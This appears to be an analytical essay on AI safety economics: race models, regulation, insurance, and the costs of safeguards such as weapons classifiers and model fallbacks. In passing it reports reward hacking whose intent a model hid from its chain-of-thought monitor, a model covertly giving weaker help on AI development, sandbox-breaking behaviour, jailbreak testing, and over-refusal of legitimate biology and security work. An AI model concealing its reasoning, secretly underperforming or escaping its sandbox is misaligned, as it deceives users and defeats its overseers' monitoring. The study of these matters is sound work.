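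The insurer has to be able to tell which AI developers are careful. Akerlof used the lemons argument to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. When the insurer raises its price to match the average risk, the healthiest people drop out, the average gets worse and the price has to rise again. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. AI developers also know more about their risks than an insurer. If the insurer charged them all the same, careful developers would find cover too expensive and the insurer would be left with the careless ones. It therefore has to inspect developers, set prices by what it finds and refuse the worst applicants. Refusal matters only if a law, a lender or a large customer requires the developer to have cover.

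This arrangement fails for very large losses. Askell and colleagues note that a harm can be too big for a company or its insurer to cover, and that a company may give too little weight to disasters it couldn't pay for. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own average loss is only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Halving the risk is worth $500 million a year to the public and $5 million to the developer. An insurer can cover some of the damage beyond the developer's assets, but it can also go bankrupt, so it would normally cap its payout. Insurance can therefore reward measures against ordinary accidents while doing little about catastrophes.

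### Regulators and the floor

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by being early, don't race to cut safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market have made companies in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the minimum level of product safety to one that regulators and consumers generally accept. AI developers face weaker versions of these incentives. In 2019 there was little regulation specific to AI, and buyers, developers and regulators all had trouble measuring how risky a system was.

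A regulator can require every seller to adopt a safety measure, even if buyers don't care about the strangers it protects. Sellers then can't gain customers by skipping it. This works only if the regulator can detect cheating and enforce the rule on every seller. A regulator that can't measure risk may be too strict or too lax. AI companies can also move abroad fairly easily, which may push countries to compete for them with looser rules.

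Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way to get regulators with enough technical skill. Gillian Hadfield is a law scholar who also worked on the 2019 paper with Askell, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. A government would choose a goal, such as high confidence that outsiders can't get a model to help them make a biological weapon. It would license private firms that can show their methods achieve this, and every developer would have to hire one. The firms could write rules, attack the model to find its weaknesses or monitor it with other AI systems. The government would check the results and could withdraw a licence.

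The firms compete for developers' business on cost and efficiency. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the earlier version of the proposal, specified that they should not compete on how far they meet public goals, because the licence fixes that. If the plan worked, developers would have to pay the safety tax, and the tax would fall because firms that found cheaper ways to reach the required result would win customers.

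Developers may choose the most lenient private regulator. Hadfield and Clark accept this risk and say the plan works only if governments supervise the regulators and are willing to punish them. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were protected from liability for bad ratings and had no formal government oversight, and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes followed repeated reports from government inspectors that federal oversight was inadequate. They add that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, there may not be enough business for several competing regulators. This is a serious problem at the frontier, where there are few developers. They also concede that governments will struggle to control bad actors as published models spread.

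### A race to the top

Anthropic has argued that competition can improve safety. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stricter safeguards once its models passed set levels of capability, and it hoped other companies would follow. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have incentives to improve their safeguards rather than weaken them. Companies would copy good practices, which might then become industry standards or law.

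Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to its own within months, that some companies built similar filters to block help with biological weapons, and that governments began to require published safety frameworks. But a rival needs a reason to copy a measure that burdens its business. Its customers may expect the measure, its staff may want it, or the company may fear stricter laws if it lags behind. These pressures are stronger when outsiders can check whether the company has adopted the measure.

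Publishing a policy costs little, so policies can spread even if competition eliminates every expensive measure. The filters are better evidence that burdensome measures can spread, because they use some compute and can block harmless questions, but Anthropic claims only that some companies adopted them. Imitation can also lower standards. The research institute GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the new risk reports in the 2026 version of the policy, though the reports still relied largely on self-reporting. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

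Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes compulsory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* rather than relying on imitation alone. Qualified third parties would test models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI research that could accelerate the other three. Licensed private firms could do the testing, as in Hadfield and Clark's plan, and a government could block a model that failed.

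### When a check doesn't pay

Buyers may pay nothing extra for proof of safety, as with the verified code in Mozilla's free browser. Even when they will pay, a test supports honest developers only if it is expensive to fake. Suppose making a model safe costs $50 million, and training an unsafe one to do well on the test costs $2 million. Both developers get the certificate and charge the same premium, so the cheater is $48 million better off and the lemons problem returns. Fines can help, but if the regulator catches one cheater in ten, the fine must exceed $480 million to make honesty more profitable. A certificate can therefore support a safety tax no larger than the cost of faking it plus the expected fine.

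Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of those they shouldn't. The 5% limit is sensible because it stops developers from passing with a model that refuses everything. But developers must compile the question banks themselves, so they can make the test easy.

An honestly run test can also give an unclear result. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. It would be hard to charge a premium, set an insurance price or block a release based on evidence like this.

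Buyers may also make poor use of good information. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental lemons market for AI with 330 online participants. They judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and earned money for correct answers. For each decision, they could choose for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Some participants saw accuracy labels, but a third of the lemons also had the high-accuracy label.

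The imperfect label still improved results, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. But because some lemons also received the label, it helped less when lemons were common, which is when buyers need it most. With three lemons in the pool, seven good systems and one lemon had the high-accuracy label. With nine lemons, one good system and three lemons had it, so a person choosing among those four at random would be right about 34% of the time, well below the 55% that the researchers expected people to manage alone.

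Another group also saw each system's data quality, which was enough to identify the one good system among nine lemons. They still gave it only about 58% of their decisions and earned about 20% less than if they had always used it. The researchers fixed the prices and simulated the sellers, so we can't infer from the experiment what premium a safe developer could charge. But the results suggest that some buyers will pass up a better product even when they have full information about it.

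Erlei and colleagues also reviewed research on other markets. Prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and led more customers to choose restaurants with better grades. Public report cards in health care also changed how providers behaved, but led them to select patients by risk, which can raise a provider's score without improving its care. An AI developer could similarly submit its safest model for testing and earn most of its money from another.

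## The case that the lead decides how much a developer can pay

A developer whose customers won't pay extra for safety may still be able to invest in it if its rivals are far enough behind. Suppose the rest of the industry needs six months to match one company's new model. The company could spend two of those months on testing and still launch first, or it could charge more and keep the customers who want the best model. If its lead were only a week, it would have little time to do either.

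On this view, a developer can give up more for safety when its lead is larger, when it would lose less by coming second, and when its rivals accept limits of their own. Safety measures have to be nearly free only when developers are level with their rivals and competing for a prize that only one of them can win. Economists and AI researchers have developed this idea in formal models of a race.

### How a lead turns into safety

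*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so more safety always slows it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

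A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. Call the leader's safety s and its lead in capability Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. So overtaking doesn't pay as long as

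s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or to full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the runner-up's payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would get by losing. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.5 can be fully safe. With a lead of 0.05, its safety level drops to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster, and it falls to zero as the lead disappears.

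In this example, the leader gives up 0.4 of its score with a lead of only 0.2. It can give up more than its lead because the runner-up also fears a disaster and keeps some safety measures of its own. The safety tax the leader can sustain equals its lead only when enmity is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 67%. With five teams and the same enmity, it is 83%, because the lead is likely to be smaller. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is 42%.

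The model's oddest result is that the risk is higher when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams at an enmity of 1, the risk is 67% if they know everyone's capability and 50% if they know nobody's, including their own. A team that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that can't see one keeps more safety on average. AI developers publish benchmark scores and sell access to their models, so they are probably nearer to the 67% case.

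In this highly simplified model, the teams choose once, the runner-up earns nothing from customers, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Each team also counts a disaster as a total loss to itself. A developer that expected to survive a disaster, because the harm would fall mostly on other people, would have less reason to hold back than these teams.

### Making it matter less who wins

A group of developers can change the enmity term in the formula even if nobody's lead changes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, to the race model. Under the clause, every developer promises in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. Losing then hurts less, because the winner keeps less and the rest goes to causes the losers also value.

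Suppose the two teams from the example above each pledge to donate half the prize, and value a donated dollar at 80 cents. Enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and with the same lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to about 0.47. Both teams gain from the pledge because the prize is now much more likely to exist.

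Bova and colleagues found that developers gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. They suggest the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody gives up an advantage by signing first. The winner might still not pay, because a company that had just built the most powerful technology in history might be able to disrupt any lawsuit over the money. Armstrong and colleagues list other ways to lower enmity, such as sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects, which may be easier to verify because they happen before anyone has won.

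### When cheaper safety buys more performance

Modeling Cooperation, Bova and colleagues' research group, describes how making safety cheaper could fail to reduce risk, though it is the obvious advice to researchers if developers will adopt only nearly free measures. In the group's scenario, researchers find a cheap way to align most AI systems and tell every company about it, but the systems that companies release a few years later are as risky as before.

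The explanation comes from a model by Robert Trager and others, in which a developer can always get more performance by accepting more risk. Suppose a developer accepts a 10% chance of a serious failure to reach a performance of 100, and a breakthrough then halves the risk at every level of performance. The developer could stay at 100 with a 5% risk, but in a race it has a strong reason to push the system to 120, where the risk is back at 10%.

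Economists call this risk compensation. Cyclists who wear helmets may ride a little faster, but they usually keep most of the added safety. A developer that keeps the added safety may lose to one that trades it for performance, so competition can eliminate all of it.

The exception is a developer that already runs its systems at the highest performance it can reach at a reasonable cost. It can't use the savings to improve performance, so cheaper safety makes its systems safer. Oddly, this means safety research helps most when developers are careless, because careless developers are the ones already at that limit. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety advance might also raise the limit, in which case some of the gain would go to performance. The alignment method used for InstructGPT, for example, made the model more useful to customers.

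The number of companies using a cheap safeguard is weak evidence that risk has fallen, because a company can install the safeguard and then give its model more freedom.

### A small lead and a commanding one

A government or a cloud company could try to give one developer a lead by selling it cheap computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Higher performance can make safety harder to achieve, and most of the results depend on how strong this trade-off is. If a system with 1% more performance is 2% less safe for the same safety spending, the trade-off has a strength of 2.

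Suppose safety and performance both rise with the square root of the compute spent on them. If the trade-off has a strength of 2, a developer that doubles its spending on both lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29%. At a strength of 0.5, the same doubling raises them by about 19%. Cheaper compute for everyone therefore makes the race safer if the strength is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1. Jensen and colleagues point out that the strength can be low or even negative if customers reject unsafe products, as they probably would with self-driving cars.

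A big enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain. Its rivals can no longer compete, so the subsidized developer can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety. This is the clearest support in the formal literature for the idea that a lead lets a developer spend more on safety, but it requires a lead so large that the race is practically over. It also assumes that performance is valuable only for winning. A company that earns more whenever its model improves would have a reason to keep improving performance.

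When the trade-off is steep, a smaller subsidy, such as half-price compute for one developer, can leave everyone less safe than no subsidy at all. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety too. In one version of the model, this happens because the rival cuts corners to keep up, and the more careful developer can't make up for the added risk.

Whether the follower's corner-cutting matters depends on who can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume only the winner can, so a larger lead always helps in their model. Jensen and colleagues mainly assume any developer can, in which case a modest lead can make the leader safer but the world more dangerous. The second assumption seems more realistic for harms such as helping an attacker, since a runner-up's model can do plenty of damage. Jensen and colleagues' conclusions are less certain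 than a proof, because they solved their model by computer for many sets of values and checked whether each claim held.

### Racing or pacing over several years

Developers can react to one another, and a model with a single choice of safety level leaves this out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to the maximum. Disaster becomes more likely the further the leading firm's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances.

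If the danger is low, the firms race permanently, and if it is high enough, racing isn't stable. In between, both racing and pacing (deliberately going slower) are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Two firms with the same technology and costs could therefore either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but the racing equilibrium remains even when safety advances almost as quickly as capability can.

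Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's capabilities. This seems to contradict the finding that knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk, but the results probably differ because they cover different lengths of time. In a single contest, seeing that a rival is close only gives a firm a reason to cut safety. Over several years, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and because the rival knows this, it has less reason to speed up.

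Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a numerical model of a race between three equally capable developers. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field, which Gan calls the takeoff period. Each developer divides its compute between customers, safety research and research on stronger models. In the model, danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the prospects of all three.

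Gan took several starting values from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three developers race through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan also assumed that they spend 50% of their compute on capability research and 5% on safety, and then set the reward for arriving early at the level that would make them choose the 50%. So the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, and the results are the changes that follow when the number of developers, the prize or the rules are different:

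| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three race, but arriving early matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
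| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Developers race in this model because each bears only part of the danger it adds but gets all the benefit of arriving sooner. Gan measures the danger by adding up the monthly risks, and calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce that total for a developer to accept it. A racing developer would need a reduction of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under a common rule chosen for the three developers' joint benefit. Most of the difference, 7.5 points, comes from the commercial prize, because a developer that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. Under a common rule everyone slows down together, so nobody's chance changes.

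Requiring more safety research doesn't remove this pressure. In Gan's model, if every developer has to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%, because developers raise capability research to 75% of their compute. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Developers in the model can leave no compute for customers because customer revenue isn't part of what they try to maximise. A real company has to serve customers to pay for its chips, so it probably couldn't cancel out as much of the safety gain.

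One developer's restraint also does little to reduce the risk. If it cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model each signatory has as much to gain from racing as before. The audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work, but Gan doesn't estimate by how much.

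The model's second remedy is ideal open source. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, because any developer's research would advance all of them equally. Each would then weigh the full danger of its own research and choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Any delay in publishing, or any private research, would bring back part of the race, and actual open-weight releases fall well short of the ideal. Gan takes the danger to be AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The model leaves out criminals who misuse the published findings and foreign rivals who could read them.

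Gan says the inputs are illustrative, and changing them changes the results. If the race has a 25% probability of causing catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no reward for arriving early makes developers choose the assumed 50%. The three developers also start level and can't adjust their speed along the way, so the model is of little use for judging how much a leader can give up for safety. But in the model, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with a probability of 55%, compared with 33% if all three are level.

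### How people play the race

There is little direct evidence on how people behave under this kind of pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and used data from 338 in their main analysis. They matched participants in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

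Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round, whatever the other player did. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When one player chose each, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These payoffs match an earlier model by Han and others, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed and safe teams pay an extra cost. Customers in that model may discover that a team has been unsafe and refuse its products. With the experiment's payoffs, a team facing a safe rival would earn more per round by skipping safety unless the chance of discovery was above 58%.

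The experiment replaced discovery with a private risk that the winner would lose all earnings from the game. The probability of this loss rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two groups.

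Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and a test of people's appetite for risk didn't predict how they played. The prize may explain part of this, because even a tiny lead wins all of it. Two players who choose Safe throughout a nine-round game tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, this brings only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the player can expect about 99 units on average.

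The effect of falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player one step behind had odds of choosing Unsafe about a third higher than a player who was level. The difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In simpler versions, which assume that race position has the same effect whatever the two players had just done, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers also looked for the effect only after their registered predictions had failed.

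The rival's last move had a much clearer influence. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of doing the same. That fits the models in which developers race because they expect others to race, and it suggests that when one company visibly takes a shortcut, others can follow. But the game was played for £2 and only the winner could be harmed, whereas AI developers have boards, lawyers and staff, and may harm strangers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with leading language models as players, and their strategies are more extreme than people's.

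### Converting costs into weeks

Developers usually measure a lead in months and a safeguard's overhead as a percentage. We can compare them using the rate at which AI gets cheaper. If the price of a given level of capability falls to a fifth in a year, a developer with a 25% overhead pays what its rivals paid about seven weeks earlier. If the price falls to a tenth, the gap is about five weeks. In general, the gap in weeks is 52 × ln(1 + overhead) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price), with the overhead written as a fraction and the fall as a multiple such as 5 or 10.

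| Overhead | Lag if prices fall fivefold a year | Lag if prices fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 1.6 days |
| 10% | 3.1 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 25% | 7.2 weeks | 5.0 weeks |
| 100% | 22 weeks | 16 weeks |

The result depends heavily on the price trend. If prices only halved each year, a 25% overhead would put a developer almost 17 weeks behind.

A delay can be converted into capability in a similar way. If the best model gains 15 points a year on an index, a six-week delay, like one at Anthropic in 2026, is worth about 1.7 points. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, it would be worth 3.5. Faster progress therefore makes a given delay harder to bear, but it makes a given overhead easier to bear if prices also fall faster.

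A developer can measure both a safeguard's overhead and a testing delay in weeks and compare them with its lead. Suppose it is 13 weeks ahead, adds a safeguard with a 25% overhead and holds its model back for six weeks of testing. Together these use up 11 to 13 weeks, leaving little or nothing of its lead. With a six-month lead, it would still have about three months left.

This calculation treats a higher cost as equivalent to a later release, but customers may not. If two models are equally good and one is priced 25% higher, a customer choosing today has a reason to pick the cheaper one, even though prices will fall by more than 25% within two months. Converting cost into delay works best for a developer whose model is clearly better than the alternatives, or one that can pay for the overhead out of its profit margin. For a developer with no lead, Leike's warning that even a 10% tax might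 be prohibitive still applies.

Delays can also accumulate, while a constant overhead does not. A constant 25% overhead keeps a developer five to seven weeks behind on cost as long as prices keep falling at the same rate. A six-week test before every release keeps it six weeks behind if work on the next model continues during the test. If that work can't start until the last model is released, the developer is 24 weeks behind after four releases. By Gan's formula, a developer competing with two rivals that arrive together has a 33% chance of the prize if it arrives when they do, 31% if it arrives six weeks later, and about 25% if it arrives 24 weeks later.

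## What safety measures now cost AI developers

Anthropic's first published overhead for its best-known safeguard was 23.7%, enough to put a developer five to seven weeks behind its rivals on cost at the price trends assumed above. A year later, the company reported an overhead of about 1% for the replacement, a delay of roughly two days. Figures now exist to test whether safety measures cost enough for customers to notice, and whether developers drop the ones that do, but most come from developers measuring their own products.

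### Classifiers that block weapons questions

The safeguard is a classifier, a second AI system that reads the user's request and the main model's answer, and blocks the exchange if it looks like help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained their classifiers on examples that another model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. The list allows explaining school chemistry but not how to purify a restricted chemical. One classifier checked the request, and another checked the answer as the main model wrote it, so it could stop the answer partway through.

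Anthropic first paid outsiders to attack an early version. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but this version also refused far too many ordinary requests. The 23.7% figure is for a later, less intrusive version, which Anthropic tested with automated attacks. This version refused more than 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations on Anthropic's chat service, though that rate is only approximate because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

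In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections that included the classifiers, without waiting for their cost to come down. It hadn't established that the model needed these protections, but couldn't rule it out. The overhead on Opus 4 was probably well below 23.7%, because a classifier of a given size adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. If Opus 4 cost five times as much to run as the model in the experiment, the same classifiers would add a little under 5%.

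*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then reduced the compute its classifiers needed. A single classifier that read the question and the answer together caught more attacks than the old pair, but used 50% more compute, so Anthropic ran it on fewer conversations. It put a smaller classifier in front, which used a third as much compute, and passed on only the tenth or so of traffic that looked suspicious. The total was about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to check everything with the large classifier.

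Next it replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate small model takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage, so the total fell from 0.43 to about 0.055, the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues also report. Newer classifier models and faster software reduced the total further.

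| Version | Compute (first version = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier first, large one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe first, large classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

All these figures come from Anthropic. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 experiment to the 0.05% in the last row. Measured from the first row, which also comes from production traffic, the drop is about a third. The final version refuses about one request in 2,000, which few customers will notice.

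The refusal rates for the earlier versions come from the first week after Anthropic put each of them on production traffic, so the design that used the most compute apparently ran there too. When Cunningham and colleagues wrote, the last version had run only in a shadow deployment from December 2025 to January 2026, judging real conversations without deciding what users saw. That deployment was on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the 1% overhead is what the version would add if Anthropic applied it to Opus 4's traffic.

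Anthropic adopted the classifiers when they were fairly expensive, kept them, and then made them nearly free. The researchers say that the cost and refusals of the 2025 version limited its use. This supports part of the strong view, since a noticeable burden created pressure to remove it, even though it didn't stop adoption. OpenAI was under similar pressure. Cunningham and colleagues note that its safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also start with a cheap filter that looks for sensitive topics, and run the expensive check only when the filter finds one.

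### Passing requests to a weaker model

The classifiers of 2025 covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic released a much more capable model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of security organisations with some safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone else with broad safeguards. If Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens if they flag suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. At launch Anthropic said the older model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

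Sending an average of 5% of tasks to a weaker model affects some users far more than others. Suppose Fable completes 80% of its users' tasks and Opus 4.8 completes 60%. If 5% of tasks go to Opus, the overall rate drops only to 79%, which would be hard to detect. But a security tester whose every task goes to Opus gets 60% and has paid for a model they can't use. A rival could win that customer without having a better model overall.

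Complaints came from these users. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, wrote for Cisco's security research group that restrictive models were slowing down the people who respond to attacks, while attackers worked without limits. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in the argument, but the complaint fits Anthropic's own help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, where the company says the models can help with routine security work but tells users to expect high fallback rates.

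After a 19-day suspension that summer, Fable returned with an additional cyber classifier, which Anthropic said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The safety measures now also affected programmers, a far larger group than security testers. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* describes a test by the benchmark group BridgeMind, in which Fable's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return. Nobody has independently verified this result. If Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Anthropic says, handing it some of the tasks shouldn't lower the score by 60 points, so the test may have counted blocked requests as failures. The complaints don't show how many customers left.

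Biology is the case where Anthropic explained its reasoning. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, it chose a performance tax on biologists over a delay tax on all its customers. Eight weeks after the launch, it released a refined classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The best models were gaining about 15 index points a year at the time, so holding the whole model back for those eight weeks would have set Anthropic back a little over two points.

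The refined classifier still blocks work on virology, toxicology and molecule design, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug research. Anthropic offers versions with fewer restrictions to verified security and life-science organisations. This replaces part of the burden of using a restricted product with the burden of applying for access, and it doesn't help anyone who can't pass the checks.

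Anthropic did change one safeguard after criticism. Fable's technical documentation revealed that the model would give weaker help with building advanced AI systems, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it stopped hiding the restriction within days of the launch. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the company's apology on his blog, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

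Market pressure led Anthropic to make the restriction visible but not to drop it, and flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 like the others. Anthropic later extended a similar restriction to a model in its main product line, Claude Opus 5.5. A hidden safeguard is harder for customers to punish, since they can't tell whether a bad answer comes from the safeguard or from the model's limits. But once they find out about it, every bad answer becomes suspect.

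Some of these restrictions would be worth having even for a company that cared nothing about safety. Blocking distillation makes it harder for competitors to copy an expensive model, and limiting help with AI development may do the same. The survival of these two restrictions is therefore weak evidence that costly safety measures can last. The biology and cyber restrictions are better evidence because they turn away paying customers and mostly protect people outside the company.

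Customers also pay some of the cost directly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that customers still pay for a request if the biology, distillation or AI development classifier stops it before the model has written anything. Anthropic says it charges for these requests because that makes it more expensive to probe the safeguards repeatedly, and because these classifiers make the fewest mistakes. It doesn't charge for requests that the cyber classifier stops at that stage.

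Interruptions have become less frequent since the launch. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. Customers can't tell whether the drop came from better classifiers or looser ones, and outsiders would need to test Anthropic's claim to find out how much each contributed.

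### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers can add classifiers and fallbacks to a finished model, but keeping its reasoning readable limits how they can build and train the model. Researchers at OpenAI call this burden the monitorability tax.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training made the model better behaved and more capable. With too much, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to. The researchers concluded that developers may have to leave the chain of thought out of training, and so give up the improvement that light training on it would bring.

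The other form is extra compute. In December 2025 an OpenAI team reported that a small model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the small model is easier to monitor but uses more compute in total. Suppose the large model solves a problem with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, while the small model needs 4,500 tokens but uses a third as much compute per token. The small model then uses as much compute as 1,500 tokens from the large one, a tax of 50%. These numbers are illustrative, and the real tax varies with the task and the pair of models. But a tax near 50% would be far above the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive.

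OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have accepted weaker monitoring in GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth. If such designs cut costs by only a few percent, as rough estimates suggest, this gives the strong view some support, since a small saving was enough to persuade a leading developer. But Astra might have become somewhat harder to monitor even with a conventional design, because ordinary improvements in training can have the same effect.

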